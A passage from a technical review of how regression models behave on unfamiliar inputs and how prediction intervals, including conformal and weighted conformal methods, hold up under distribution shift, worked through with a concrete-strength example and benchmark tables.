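| Networks with layer normalisation | 0.59–0.60 | 0.50 |
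| Network without it | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Layer normalisation also helped when networks estimated ages from photographs of people whose ethnic group was missing from the training data. But a bound alone does not explain the protein result, because XGBoost's predictions are also bounded and it did worst on the large proteins. Ziomek and colleagues warn that a stable prediction can be wrong, for instance when a linear trend continues beyond the training data.

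### Drift towards the best constant

Some networks without a proven bound also become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, drift towards one particular constant as their inputs become less familiar. They call it the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction c that minimises the average training loss when the network has to ignore the input:

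OCS = the c that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(c, yᵢ).

Under squared error, this is the average outcome in the training data.

They tested the idea on eight datasets, most of them made up of images:

- **Photographs of objects and animals.** Networks trained on CIFAR10 met corrupted images, and networks trained on ImageNet met sketches and artistic renditions. OfficeHome tested new visual styles, and two BREEDS datasets tested unfamiliar subtypes of known classes.
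- **Skin lesions and faces.** The test images were lesions from patients in other countries and blurred faces.
- **Amazon reviews.** The test reviews came from new users, and Kang and colleagues kept only those the model got wrong, to make the shift stronger.

Ordinary classifiers used a cross-entropy loss, and networks that predicted the reward for choosing each class used squared error. The skin and face networks predicted a mean and a standard deviation and used a Gaussian likelihood loss. The squared-error results therefore cover only rewards attached to class labels, not continuous outcomes such as concrete strength.

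Kang and colleagues measured how much a test set differed from the training data by training a simple classifier to separate the two. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the average probability this classifier assigns to the correct label on the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the sets perfectly. As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the OCS under all three losses.

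A test set made up of one familiar kind of training image would get a high OOD score even if the model handled it well, because the set would be easy to tell apart from the training data as a whole. Distances to the OCS can be compared only between datasets with similar mixes of outcomes, because predictions for mostly average cases would be near the average anyway.

### Why the drift happens

A layer multiplies the features φ(x) from the layer before by weights W, adds biases b and applies an activation σ. The layers after it, written together as g, turn the result into a prediction:

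f(x) = g(σ(Wφ(x) + b)).

Training fits the weights to the features of familiar inputs. Kang and colleagues found that the features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the directions to which the weights respond, so Wφ(x) shrinks, especially in later layers. If Wφ(x) reached zero, the output would be g(σ(b)), which is the same for every input. In the digit and CIFAR10 networks they tested, this constant was close to the OCS. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) found that bias terms drive networks towards the OCS early in training, which may explain why.

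The networks trained with a Gaussian likelihood predicted larger standard deviations as the shift grew, consistent with the optimal constant solution (OCS) for that loss, so the outputs do not simply get smaller.

The supporting theory covers a much narrower case. The proofs assume two classes, a deep ReLU network, inputs within a fixed distance of the origin, and an exponential loss, so they don't cover squared error. They show that outputs shrink if an unfamiliar input's features fall outside a narrow set of directions, but Kang and colleagues only hypothesise that the features of unfamiliar inputs usually do. They also show that a bias in the last layer depends on the labels of the training points closest to the decision boundary. This bias matches the OCS only if those points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

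The experiments also produced exceptions. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to mislead a classifier. Although these adversarial inputs had a higher OOD score than ordinary test images, the classifier's predictions for them lay farther from the OCS, and their features were larger. The predictions of a network that estimated age from faces moved towards the OCS when the images were blurred, but away from it, to higher ages, when random pixels were corrupted. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have treated the rough texture as wrinkles, but they are not sure.

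### Using the drift to abstain

If the OCS favours a safe action, predictions that drift towards it make decisions more cautious without a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues tested this with a classifier that could abstain. The reward was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of every option, then took the option with the highest predicted reward.

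If P is the probability that a class is right for a given image, the expected reward for choosing it is

1·P − 4·(1 − P) = 5P − 4.

An accurate reward model therefore chooses a class only when P is above 0.8. CIFAR10 has ten equally common classes, so the average reward for choosing any one of them is

0.1·1 + 0.9·(−4) = −3.5.

Abstaining always earns 0, so a network at the OCS abstains. It can also abstain before reaching the OCS. If the predicted reward for the right class starts at +1 and the prediction for abstaining stays near 0, the first falls below the second after moving about 22% of the way towards −3.5.

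Kang and colleagues compared three methods on CIFAR10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets:

1. The reward network took the option with the highest predicted reward.
2. An ordinary classifier, trained with cross-entropy, took its most likely class. Its OCS is the mix of classes in the training data, which gives it no reason to abstain.
3. An "oracle" classifier abstained when its highest probability was below the threshold implied by the rewards. Its probabilities had been calibrated on labelled data from the shifted test set, which a real user would not normally have.

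The reward network, the oracle and the ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on the training distribution. As the shift grew, the reward network and the oracle abstained more often, while the ordinary classifier almost never did. The reward network's advantage over the ordinary classifier also grew, and was large compared with its shortfall from the oracle.

The comparison shows that the choice of training target can make a model more cautious, but it does not show that predicting rewards is a better way to abstain than a confidence threshold. It did not include an ordinary classifier that abstained below 80% confidence without seeing labels from the shifted data. Some of the reward network's advantage may come just from having the option to abstain. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not better than the best existing ones.

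### When the trick fails

The drift leads to abstention only if the risky action has a negative average reward in the source data. The average reward for predicting a class that makes up a share p of the examples is 5p − 4. If 90% of the parts in a factory's source data are sound, a model that sorts parts under these rewards will have an OCS of +0.5 for calling a part sound. Drift towards the OCS would then make the model more likely to pass an unfamiliar part than to abstain.

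Records of past decisions can cause the same problem. The OCS for an action is its average reward over the cases where someone took it. If skilled inspectors chose a class only when they were fairly sure, and were right 90% of the time, the average reward for choosing it would also be +0.5, even if the class were rare.

The drift could favour either the new mix or the proven one, depending on how many comparable mixes in the source data were strong enough. If 60% were, the average payoff of using a new mix would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14, and the drift would favour the proven mix, whose payoff is −2. If 95% were, the average would be 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = +7, and the drift would favour the new mix. Giving failures more weight in training could push this average below −2, but it would also lower the predicted payoffs for familiar mixes and lead the builder to reject some good ones.

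The unfamiliar examples in a model's fine-tuning data can also affect what it does on unfamiliar inputs, so the overall average of the training data may not predict its behavior there. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) studied a language model fine-tuned to answer questions. On unfamiliar questions, its answers approached the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. The model either guessed at random or abstained, depending on the reward function.

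### Straight lines and constants

Xu and colleagues found that predictions far from the training data follow straight lines, while Kang and colleagues found that they drift towards a constant. These findings mostly describe different situations. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They attribute the drift towards a constant to normalisation, high-dimensional inputs and classifier outputs, which are bounded because they are probabilities. Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar changes in the features of networks without it.

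The direction of the shift probably matters as well. Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to inputs that move ever farther from the origin. Kang and colleagues used sketches, blurred images and other unfamiliar inputs whose pixel values were not especially large. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that when a wide ReLU network has very many inputs, its kernel is nearly constant at moderate distances, where much of the space is already unfamiliar. The same plain ReLU network's predictions could therefore drift towards a constant on an unfamiliar image and still diverge if someone multiplied every pixel value by a thousand.

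There is still no general rule for when the drift occurs or how strong it will be. A concrete model with a handful of inputs is closer to the setting where the predictions of plain ReLU networks continue in straight lines, so the builder should not count on its predictions drifting towards the average.

Rocha and colleagues also argue that predicting a constant can be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible mid-range value than one that is visibly diverging. This is a serious problem when a person reads the point prediction. An engineer might question a strength of 200 MPa but accept 40 MPa, even if it is only the average of the source data. The argument is weaker when the constant is a predicted reward that leads to a safe action, but it applies fully when the average reward favors the risky action.

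Unlike a Gaussian process, a network trained only on squared error provides no uncertainty estimate to indicate when its prediction comes from its biases instead of the input. Kang and colleagues' Gaussian likelihood networks predicted larger standard deviations under most shifts, but a wider interval can still miss the outcome.

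## Choosing an uncertainty estimate

The builder's point prediction of 41 MPa doesn't show how likely the new mix is to fall below 35 MPa. A prediction interval does, but some methods estimate only the noise in the outcome, so their intervals don't necessarily widen at an unfamiliar input. Others also estimate uncertainty about the regression function. Conformal prediction can start from any of these models and set the interval's width from the model's errors on held-out data.

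Coverage alone is a poor way to compare methods. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) points out that an interval containing every possible outcome always has full coverage but is useless. A good interval is as narrow as possible while still reaching the stated coverage.

### Gaussian processes

The variance formula in the previous section describes uncertainty about the function. Adding the noise variance σ² gives the variance of the outcome, and a 95% interval is then

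mean(x) ± 1.96 · √(variance(x) + σ²).

A Gaussian process's prediction interval widens away from the source inputs because the predictive variance rises there. Its coverage is right only if the noise is close to normal and the kernel suits the function. Exact computation is also slow on large datasets, since the running time grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

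A Bayesian neural network uses the training data to update a prior distribution over its weights to a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. Its prediction averages over that posterior. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for all but very small networks, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often an independent normal distribution for each weight. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random subset of units each time the network makes a prediction, so repeated passes act like predictions from different networks.

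A deep ensemble trains several networks separately, usually about five, from different random starting weights. In all three methods, each network m can output both a mean μₘ(x) and a noise variance σₘ²(x). The total variance for M networks is

(1/M) · Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))² + (1/M) · Σ σₘ²(x),

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term measures disagreement between the networks and represents epistemic uncertainty. The second represents noise.

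Suppose five networks predict 39, 40, 41, 42 and 43 MPa for the new mix, each with a noise standard deviation of 4. Their disagreement adds 2 to the variance and the noise adds 16, so the 95% interval is 41 ± 8.3 MPa. If all five had extrapolated along the same straight line and predicted 41, the interval would be 41 ± 7.8 MPa, whether or not the line was right.

Agreement between the networks in a deep ensemble is weak evidence that they are correct. The networks normally train on the same data, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that they disagree only because of randomness in training. In a synthetic test, *Position* (2025) found a region where the ensemble was systematically wrong but gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty and overestimated the noise. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*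 (2025) suggests that the networks' predictions may even converge under extreme extrapolation.

Bayesian neural networks have a related weakness. As Slavutsky and Blei (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, the posterior over the weights doesn't depend on the new input. The interval widens at an unfamiliar input only if the plausible weights give different predictions there. Slavutsky and Blei propose a prior that depends on the new input. For three real regression datasets, they report point errors but not coverage, so these results don't show whether the intervals are reliable.

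### Distributional and quantile models

A distributional model predicts the parameters of an outcome distribution. NGBoost, for example, uses boosted trees to predict the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. The standard deviation can vary between inputs, but it represents only noise.

Quantile regression predicts the ends of the interval without assuming a normal distribution. For a quantile level τ and a prediction q, the training loss is

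τ · (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y < q.

A small increase in q reduces the loss by τ per unit for each outcome above q and increases it by 1 − τ per unit for each outcome below. These effects balance when a share τ of the outcomes lies below q. Fitting the quantiles at τ = 0.025 and τ = 0.975 gives a 95% interval. Neural networks and boosted trees can both minimise this loss. A quantile forest instead estimates the quantiles from the training outcomes that fall in the same leaves as the new input.

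These models also estimate the spread of outcomes rather than uncertainty about the function. Dewolf and colleagues add that an interval is built from quantiles in the tails, where there are few examples to learn from.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses a model's errors on calibration data to decide how much room for error to allow. The builder only needs a lower bound, which simplifies the procedure:

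1. Split the labelled source data into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Train a model f on the training set.
3. Give each calibration example a score equal to the over-prediction, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ.
4. Compute k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest score.
5. For a new input x, use f(x) − q as the lower bound.

Here α is the share of outcomes that may fall below the bound. Suppose the builder chooses α = 0.2 and has nine calibration specimens, with over-predictions of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 MPa. Then k = 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth smallest over-prediction is 5, so the lower bound is 41 − 5 = 36 MPa.

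The method works for any model if the calibration examples and the new mix are exchangeable. The new mix's over-prediction is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine from calibration. The bound fails only if the new over-prediction is one of the two largest, so the coverage is at least 80%.

The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so coverage can be higher for ordinary mixes and lower for unusual ones. Small calibration sets also limit the confidence level. With α = 0.1, the builder would have to use the largest score, 8, and the bound would drop to 33 MPa. A finite 95% bound needs at least 19 calibration examples.

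Other scores produce two-sided intervals:

- **Absolute error** gives f(x) ± q, which has the same width everywhere.
- **Conformalised quantile regression (CQR)** starts from a quantile interval [l(x), u(x)]. Its score is the larger of l(x) − y and y − u(x), and it moves both ends outwards by q. If q is negative, the interval shrinks.
- **A conformal Gaussian process** divides the absolute error by the process's standard deviation s(x). The interval is the mean ± q·s(x), so it still widens away from the source data.

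Exchangeability fails in the concrete example because the calibration specimens are all at most 28 days old and the new prediction is for 90 days. If the straight-line extrapolation raised every over-prediction by 3 MPa, only six of the nine would be within the 5 MPa allowance, instead of eight. This change would not show up in the calibration data, and the 36 MPa bound has no guarantee at 90 days.

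Coverage can rise when exchangeability fails. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), noise was larger for large inputs, and small inputs were more common in deployment. The coverage of a 90% conformal interval rose from 0.900 to 0.946 because the interval was wider than necessary.

### A benchmark with three degrees of shift

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with 95% intervals throughout. They tuned every method on source data only and repeated each test five times with different random splits.

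For the in-distribution test, they split the source data at random. For soft shift, they drew source and deployment sets that overlapped but had different mixes of cases, as in the power-plant example. On the engine and air-quality datasets, the draw depended on the fault type or date, which were not inputs, so the relation between inputs and outcome could change as well. Under hard shift, the deployment data came from a separate regime:

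| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Source data | Hard-shift deployment data | Growth in point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days | 3.6-fold |
| Energy | Heating load | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6-fold |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4-fold |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 | 70-fold |
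| Naval | Compressor decay | Ship speed up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14-fold |
| Jet engines | Remaining life | Compressor fault | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4-fold |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide | Before 1 December 2004 | From that date | 2-fold |

For the 11 methods that always answer, the last column compares the median error across methods with their in-distribution error. The first five datasets require extrapolation, and the other two involve conditional shift.

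The next table gives coverage averaged over the seven datasets. For the worst subgroup, Lawal and colleagues divided each soft-shift test set into bands, such as ranges of concrete age or humidity, and took the band with the lowest coverage. Width is the average under hard shift, as a share of the dataset's full range of outcomes.

| Method | In distribution | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
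|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
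| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal, absolute error | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CQR | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted CQR, answered cases only | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

In distribution, the four conformal methods covered at least 0.946 of outcomes on every dataset. The Bayesian networks, dropout and deep ensembles have no coverage guarantee, but they never fell below 0.92. Boosted quantile trees did not reach 0.90 on any dataset.

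Soft shift reduced average coverage only modestly, but for most methods, coverage was 0.05 to 0.10 lower in the worst subgroup than on average. In the concrete, yacht and naval data, the subgroups were bands of the shifted variable, so this gap measured how coverage varied with that variable. The gap was about 0.04 for the conformal Gaussian process and weighted CQR, which both adjust their intervals to the new inputs.

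Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for the methods that always return a prediction. Coverage averaged 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets and 0.81 on the engine and air-quality data. Methods lost more coverage where their point errors grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74. But the three methods with the smallest point errors (split conformal prediction with absolute errors, NGBoost and the quantile forest) had coverage of only 0.40 to 0.55, because their intervals did not widen enough.

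Lawal and colleagues also compared the methods by interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. No method had the best score on more than two datasets under hard shift, and a statistical test found no consistent ranking (p = 0.63). The test had little power with only seven datasets, so real differences may exist.

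### How the intervals failed

The Energy dataset shows why the tree-based methods failed. Heating load rises with the glazing ratio, and the observed average at 40% glazing was 25.4 kWh/m². The quantile forest and CQR, which used boosted trees here, both predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. Their intervals did not move up either, and coverage was between 0.02 and 0.04 for all the tree-based methods that never abstain. Conformal calibration could not correct this because it was based on errors at glazing ratios where the trees still predicted well.

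The Gaussian process predicted 21.9 on the same data, which was even further from the truth, but its interval widened by an amount that depended on the kernel. With a standard smooth kernel, coverage on Energy was 0.08. Kernels chosen by validation on source data raised it to 0.48, and raised the conformal version's coverage from 0.25 to 0.72.

On the naval data, the same tuning had the opposite effect. With the standard kernel, the intervals covered every outcome but were about twice as wide as the full range of outcomes in the dataset. The tuned kernels reduced the width to 1.39 times that range and the coverage to 0.80. Tuning also lowered the conformal version's coverage from 1.00 to 0.54. A Gaussian process can achieve high coverage with intervals too wide to inform a decision, and source data do not show which kernel will give a useful width.

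The deep ensemble came closest on Energy, with a prediction of 24.5, and had the best interval score there. Across the datasets, its intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. But they did not widen enough, and average coverage was only 0.60. Multiplying all the widths by the same factor could raise coverage and preserve their ordering. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor estimated on source data would be large enough in deployment. Rescaling split conformal intervals of constant width cannot show which predictions are worse, because the widths would still all be equal.

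### Coverage through abstention

Weighted CQR uses estimated density ratios to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the deployment inputs. When the calibration data cannot support a finite interval, the method returns an infinite one, which Lawal and colleagues count as abstention.

It abstained on 85% of cases under hard shift, averaged over the seven datasets, and on 98% across the five extrapolation datasets. Its coverage of 0.88 in the table is therefore calculated only from the cases it answered, which came from four datasets, and is not comparable with the coverage of a method that always answers.

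| Dataset | Effective sample size, soft shift | Abstention, soft shift | Abstention, hard shift | Coverage when answering, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 97% | 0.67 |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 37% | 0.97 |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 68% | 0.95 |

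The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted calibration examples that would be as informative as the weighted set. Under soft shift, weighted CQR abstained often when this number was in the tens or lower, and almost never when it was above 120. On the six datasets where the exact density ratios behind the soft shift were known, using them raised abstention from 26% to 28%, so better ratio estimates would not have reduced it.

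Abstaining also does not make the remaining answers reliable. On the concrete data, the method answered about eight cases per run under hard shift and covered only 67% of them. On the engine and air-quality data, it covered 97% and 95% of the cases it answered, but this coverage was not guaranteed, because reweighting cannot correct conditional shift.

### Splitting and tuning on source data

How a developer splits the data can invalidate conformal intervals even without a shift. The engine dataset has many rows per engine. In the main benchmark, Lawal and colleagues kept all rows from an engine together, so calibration errors came from engines the model had not seen. When they split the rows at random, the model trained and calibrated on the same engines, and the calibration errors became too small to represent errors on new engines.

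Across the four conformal methods, row-level calibration lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points and made the intervals 10% to 30% narrower, so the worse intervals would have looked more precise. For split conformal prediction with absolute errors, coverage fell from 0.96 to 0.90 overall, and from 0.90 to 0.78 in the worst band of remaining life. For the same reason, a builder who wants predictions for new mixes should not put specimens of one mix in both the training and calibration sets.

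Tuning on source data helped only when deployment resembled the source. Lawal and colleagues checked whether improving the interval score on source validation data also improved it on the test set. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 in distribution and 0.40 under soft shift, but 0.04 under hard shift. Tuned settings beat the defaults in 59% of cases in distribution, 58% under soft shift and 49% under hard shift.

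Tuning gave no average gain under hard shift, but it had large effects in both directions on individual datasets. Kernel tuning made the conformal Gaussian process's interval score 60% better on Energy and 419% worse on the naval data. With default settings for every method, average coverage under hard shift was 0.37 to 0.73, so the overall conclusion did not depend on tuning.

### Other regression benchmarks

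Dewolf and colleagues' earlier comparison used random splits of ten datasets. Coverage varied widely across datasets without conformal calibration, and calibration brought it close to the intended 90%. These results agree with Lawal and colleagues' in-distribution test, but random splits could not have revealed the failures under shift.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön tested 10 methods on 12 image datasets in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023). The methods' 90% intervals were accurate without a shift. In one test, the researchers trained networks to count cells in images with 50 to 150 cells, then tested them on images with 1 to 200. Coverage fell to about 59% for an ensemble whose members each predicted a mean and a variance. Coverage fell each time they narrowed the range of counts in the training images. None of the five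 methods that made a prediction for every image reached 90% coverage on any of the six real-world datasets, even though all had been calibrated on held-out images. Gustafsson and colleagues warned that conformal guarantees can create a false sense of security when users overlook the exchangeability condition.

Abstention helps only if the score used to reject cases identifies the ones where the intervals fail. One method rejects images whose features inside the network are unusual compared with those of the training images. On cell images, it raised coverage from about 54% to 89% for a single network, but rejected nearly half the images. On heart scans, it rejected about 29% of images, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%.

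A recent study of steel found a similar loss of coverage on tabular data. Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026), in *SteelAgent*, report results for 90% CQR intervals for tensile strength when different parts of the data are withheld from training:

| Withheld data | Coverage | Average width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole steel grades | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole steel families | 76.1% | 385 |
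| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 |

Coverage was less than half as high on new sources as on random records, but the intervals were only 9% wider, so users could not have recognised the drop in coverage from the interval width.

Several other comparisons are narrower. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, built 1,375 prediction tasks with shifted materials data. They judged uncertainty estimates by how closely they followed the size of the errors, not by interval coverage. An estimate can do fairly well on that measure and still give intervals that are much too narrow, as the deep ensemble did on the engineering data.

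*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared models of turbulent flow outside their training region. An exact Gaussian process represented the uncertainty best. A deep ensemble came second but was overconfident at the border of the training data. In Gustafsson and colleagues' real-world image tests, which did not include Gaussian processes, ensembles performed best among the methods that always made a prediction.

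TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables, was also absent from Lawal and colleagues' benchmark. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes, using default settings and no distribution shift. The Gaussian processes often had better (lower) interval scores when data were scarce, and TabPFN tended to do better on complex functions with more data. On one function with 10 inputs and 100 training examples, the Gaussian process scored 0.11 and TabPFN 2.46. On another with 10 inputs and 400 examples, the Gaussian process scored 1.59 and TabPFN 0.50.

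Accurate point predictions did not ensure good intervals there either. On a buckling problem with 40 examples and little noise, the Gaussian process had less than half TabPFN's point error but more than twice its interval score. Its intervals were so narrow that penalties for true values falling outside them made up nearly all of the score.

### What a practitioner can choose

If deployment cases are exchangeable with the calibration data, the evidence supports conformal calibration around whichever model gives the narrowest useful intervals. CQR is a natural choice when the noise varies between inputs. A conformal Gaussian process is a good candidate when there are few examples and a suitable kernel is available. The calibration set must be large enough for the chosen α, and it must be split by the kind of new case expected in deployment, such as a new engine or a new mix.

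Lawal and colleagues' results favour the conformal Gaussian process and weighted CQR under covariate shift with overlapping inputs, especially in the worst subgroups. Weighted CQR needs a sample of deployment inputs and enough relevant calibration data to avoid frequent abstention. The conformal Gaussian process answers every case but has no coverage guarantee under the shift.

The clearest choice for extrapolation is to avoid tree-based intervals when the outcome is likely to keep changing beyond the source range. The benchmarks do not show that any replacement works reliably. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting results from several kernels or network types instead of trusting the one that source validation selects. It is unclear whether rescaled ensembles would keep their coverage, or how TabPFN's intervals compare under the same hard shifts. Under conditional shift, too, a method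 that performs well on one dataset may not do so on the next.

The builder's problem closely matches the hard shift in the concrete data, where the conformal Gaussian process covered essentially every outcome and weighted CQR abstained on 97% of cases. The builder could use the Gaussian process for a cautious bound, but its coverage of 0.32 on the yacht data is a reason not to treat that bound as guaranteed. Measuring comparable mixes at 90 days would be a better basis for the decision. Four measurements would be enough for a finite 80% lower bound if their errors were exchangeable with the new mix's error.

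## Recalibrating intervals for shifted inputs

Suppose the builder tests nine comparable mixes at 90 days, and the model's over-predictions happen to be the same as before: −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 MPa. Age is no longer a problem, but most of the tested mixes contain little fly ash, a power-station by-product that replaces some of the cement, while most of the mixes the builder plans to use contain a lot. The three high-ash mixes in the test have the three largest over-predictions. Split conformal prediction counts all nine errors equally and gives a lower bound of 36 MPa, which is too optimistic for a population with more ash.

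Weighted conformal prediction, the method behind weighted CQR, corrects for this by weighting each error by its density ratio. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and proved its guarantee.

### Weighted conformal prediction

For a lower bound, the procedure is:

1. Compute the over-prediction f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for each of the n calibration examples, as in split conformal prediction.
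2. Give each calibration example its density ratio w(xᵢ) as a weight, and give the new input x the weight w(x).
3. Divide every weight by the total of all n + 1 weights, so that the shares add up to 1.
4. Place each calibration example's share at its over-prediction, and the new input's share at infinity.
5. Let q be the smallest value with a share of at least 1 − α at or below it.
6. Use f(x) − q as the lower bound. If q is infinite, there is no finite bound.

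If low-ash mixes are half as common in deployment as among the tested mixes, and high-ash mixes are twice as common, the six smallest over-predictions have weight 0.5 and the three largest have weight 2. The table shows the summed weights for two possible new mixes, one with weight 2 and one with weight 3.

| Over-prediction (MPa) | Weight | Running total | Share so far, new mix has weight 2 | Share so far, new mix has weight 3 |
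|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 2 (six mixes) | 0.5 each | 3 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Infinity | 2 or 3 | 11 or 12 | 1 | 1 |

With α = 0.2, the builder needs a share of at least 0.8 of the weight. A new mix with weight 2 reaches this share at an over-prediction of 8, so the lower bound is 41 − 8 = 33 MPa, below the 35 MPa that the design requires. For a mix with weight 3, the finite over-predictions have only 9/12 of the weight, so no finite bound exists. In general, a finite bound exists only if w(x) is at most α/(1 − α) times the total calibration weight. Here, that limit is 2.25.

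The share at infinity accounts for the new mix's own over-prediction, which is unknown. Leaving out this share makes the bound too optimistic, especially with few examples. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a case with ten equally weighted examples and a 90% target, where coverage without the share is only 9/11, or 82%.

The weights are right because they are proportional to each mix's chance of being the new one when we know all ten mixes but not which is new. If the mixes were exchangeable, each would have a one-in-ten chance. Under covariate shift, the chance is proportional to the mix's density ratio, so a mix of a kind that is rare in calibration and common in deployment is more likely to be the new one. The shares are therefore the probabilities that the new over-prediction takes each of the ten values, and it is at or below the weighted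 quantile with probability at least 1 − α.

This guarantee holds for any model and any number of calibration examples, under four conditions:

- The shift is purely a covariate shift.
- The density ratio is finite at every input that occurs in deployment, which rules out the builder's original specimens.
- The density ratio is known, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels in step 3.
- The deployment distribution does not depend on the training or calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. An optimiser that uses the model to choose inputs breaks this condition and requires different weights.

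Coverage can be well above 1 − α when a few examples carry much of the weight, because the running share then rises in large steps. Li (2026) proves in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* that adding a random draw makes coverage exactly 1 − α. For the mix with weight 3, Li's rule would give a bound of 36 MPa with probability 13%, 33 MPa with probability 67%, and no finite bound with probability 20%. A conservative decision layer should use the version without the random draw, because exact coverage doesn't justify letting chance decide whether a mix passes.

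### Effective sample size

The usual formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The builder's weights add up to 9 and their squares add up to 6 × 0.25 + 3 × 4 = 13.5, so the nine mixes have an effective sample size of 9²/13.5 = 6.

Tibshirani and colleagues describe the formula for the effective sample size, n_eff, as a heuristic, but it worked well in their test on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. They split the data at random 5,000 times and drew test cases that favoured certain frequencies and flow conditions. With a 90% target, average coverage on these cases was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true density ratios as weights. Weighted coverage varied more from split to split than unweighted coverage did on unshifted data. When they reran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only n_eff calibration examples, coverage varied almost as much as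 it had with weights, so the smaller effective sample size explains the extra variation.

For a large calibration set, n_eff is close to n divided by the source average of w². This average can grow quickly with the number of inputs. If one normally distributed input shifts by one standard deviation, the average is e, or about 2.7. With ten such independent inputs, it is e¹⁰, so 22,000 calibration examples give an n_eff of about 1. Pournaderi (2026) simulated a shift with an average of about 500 in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*. With 500 calibration examples, 38% of test cases received an infinite interval.

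Pournaderi proves that, for a fixed score, every rule for choosing a threshold from the calibration data has a coverage error of order 1/√n_eff on some problem.

### Estimating the density ratio

Builders rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it from the recipes of the planned mixes, without waiting for any strength tests. The usual tool is a classifier that separates calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If p(x) is its estimated probability that an input x comes from deployment, and it saw equal numbers of both kinds, the estimated ratio is

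ŵ(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)).

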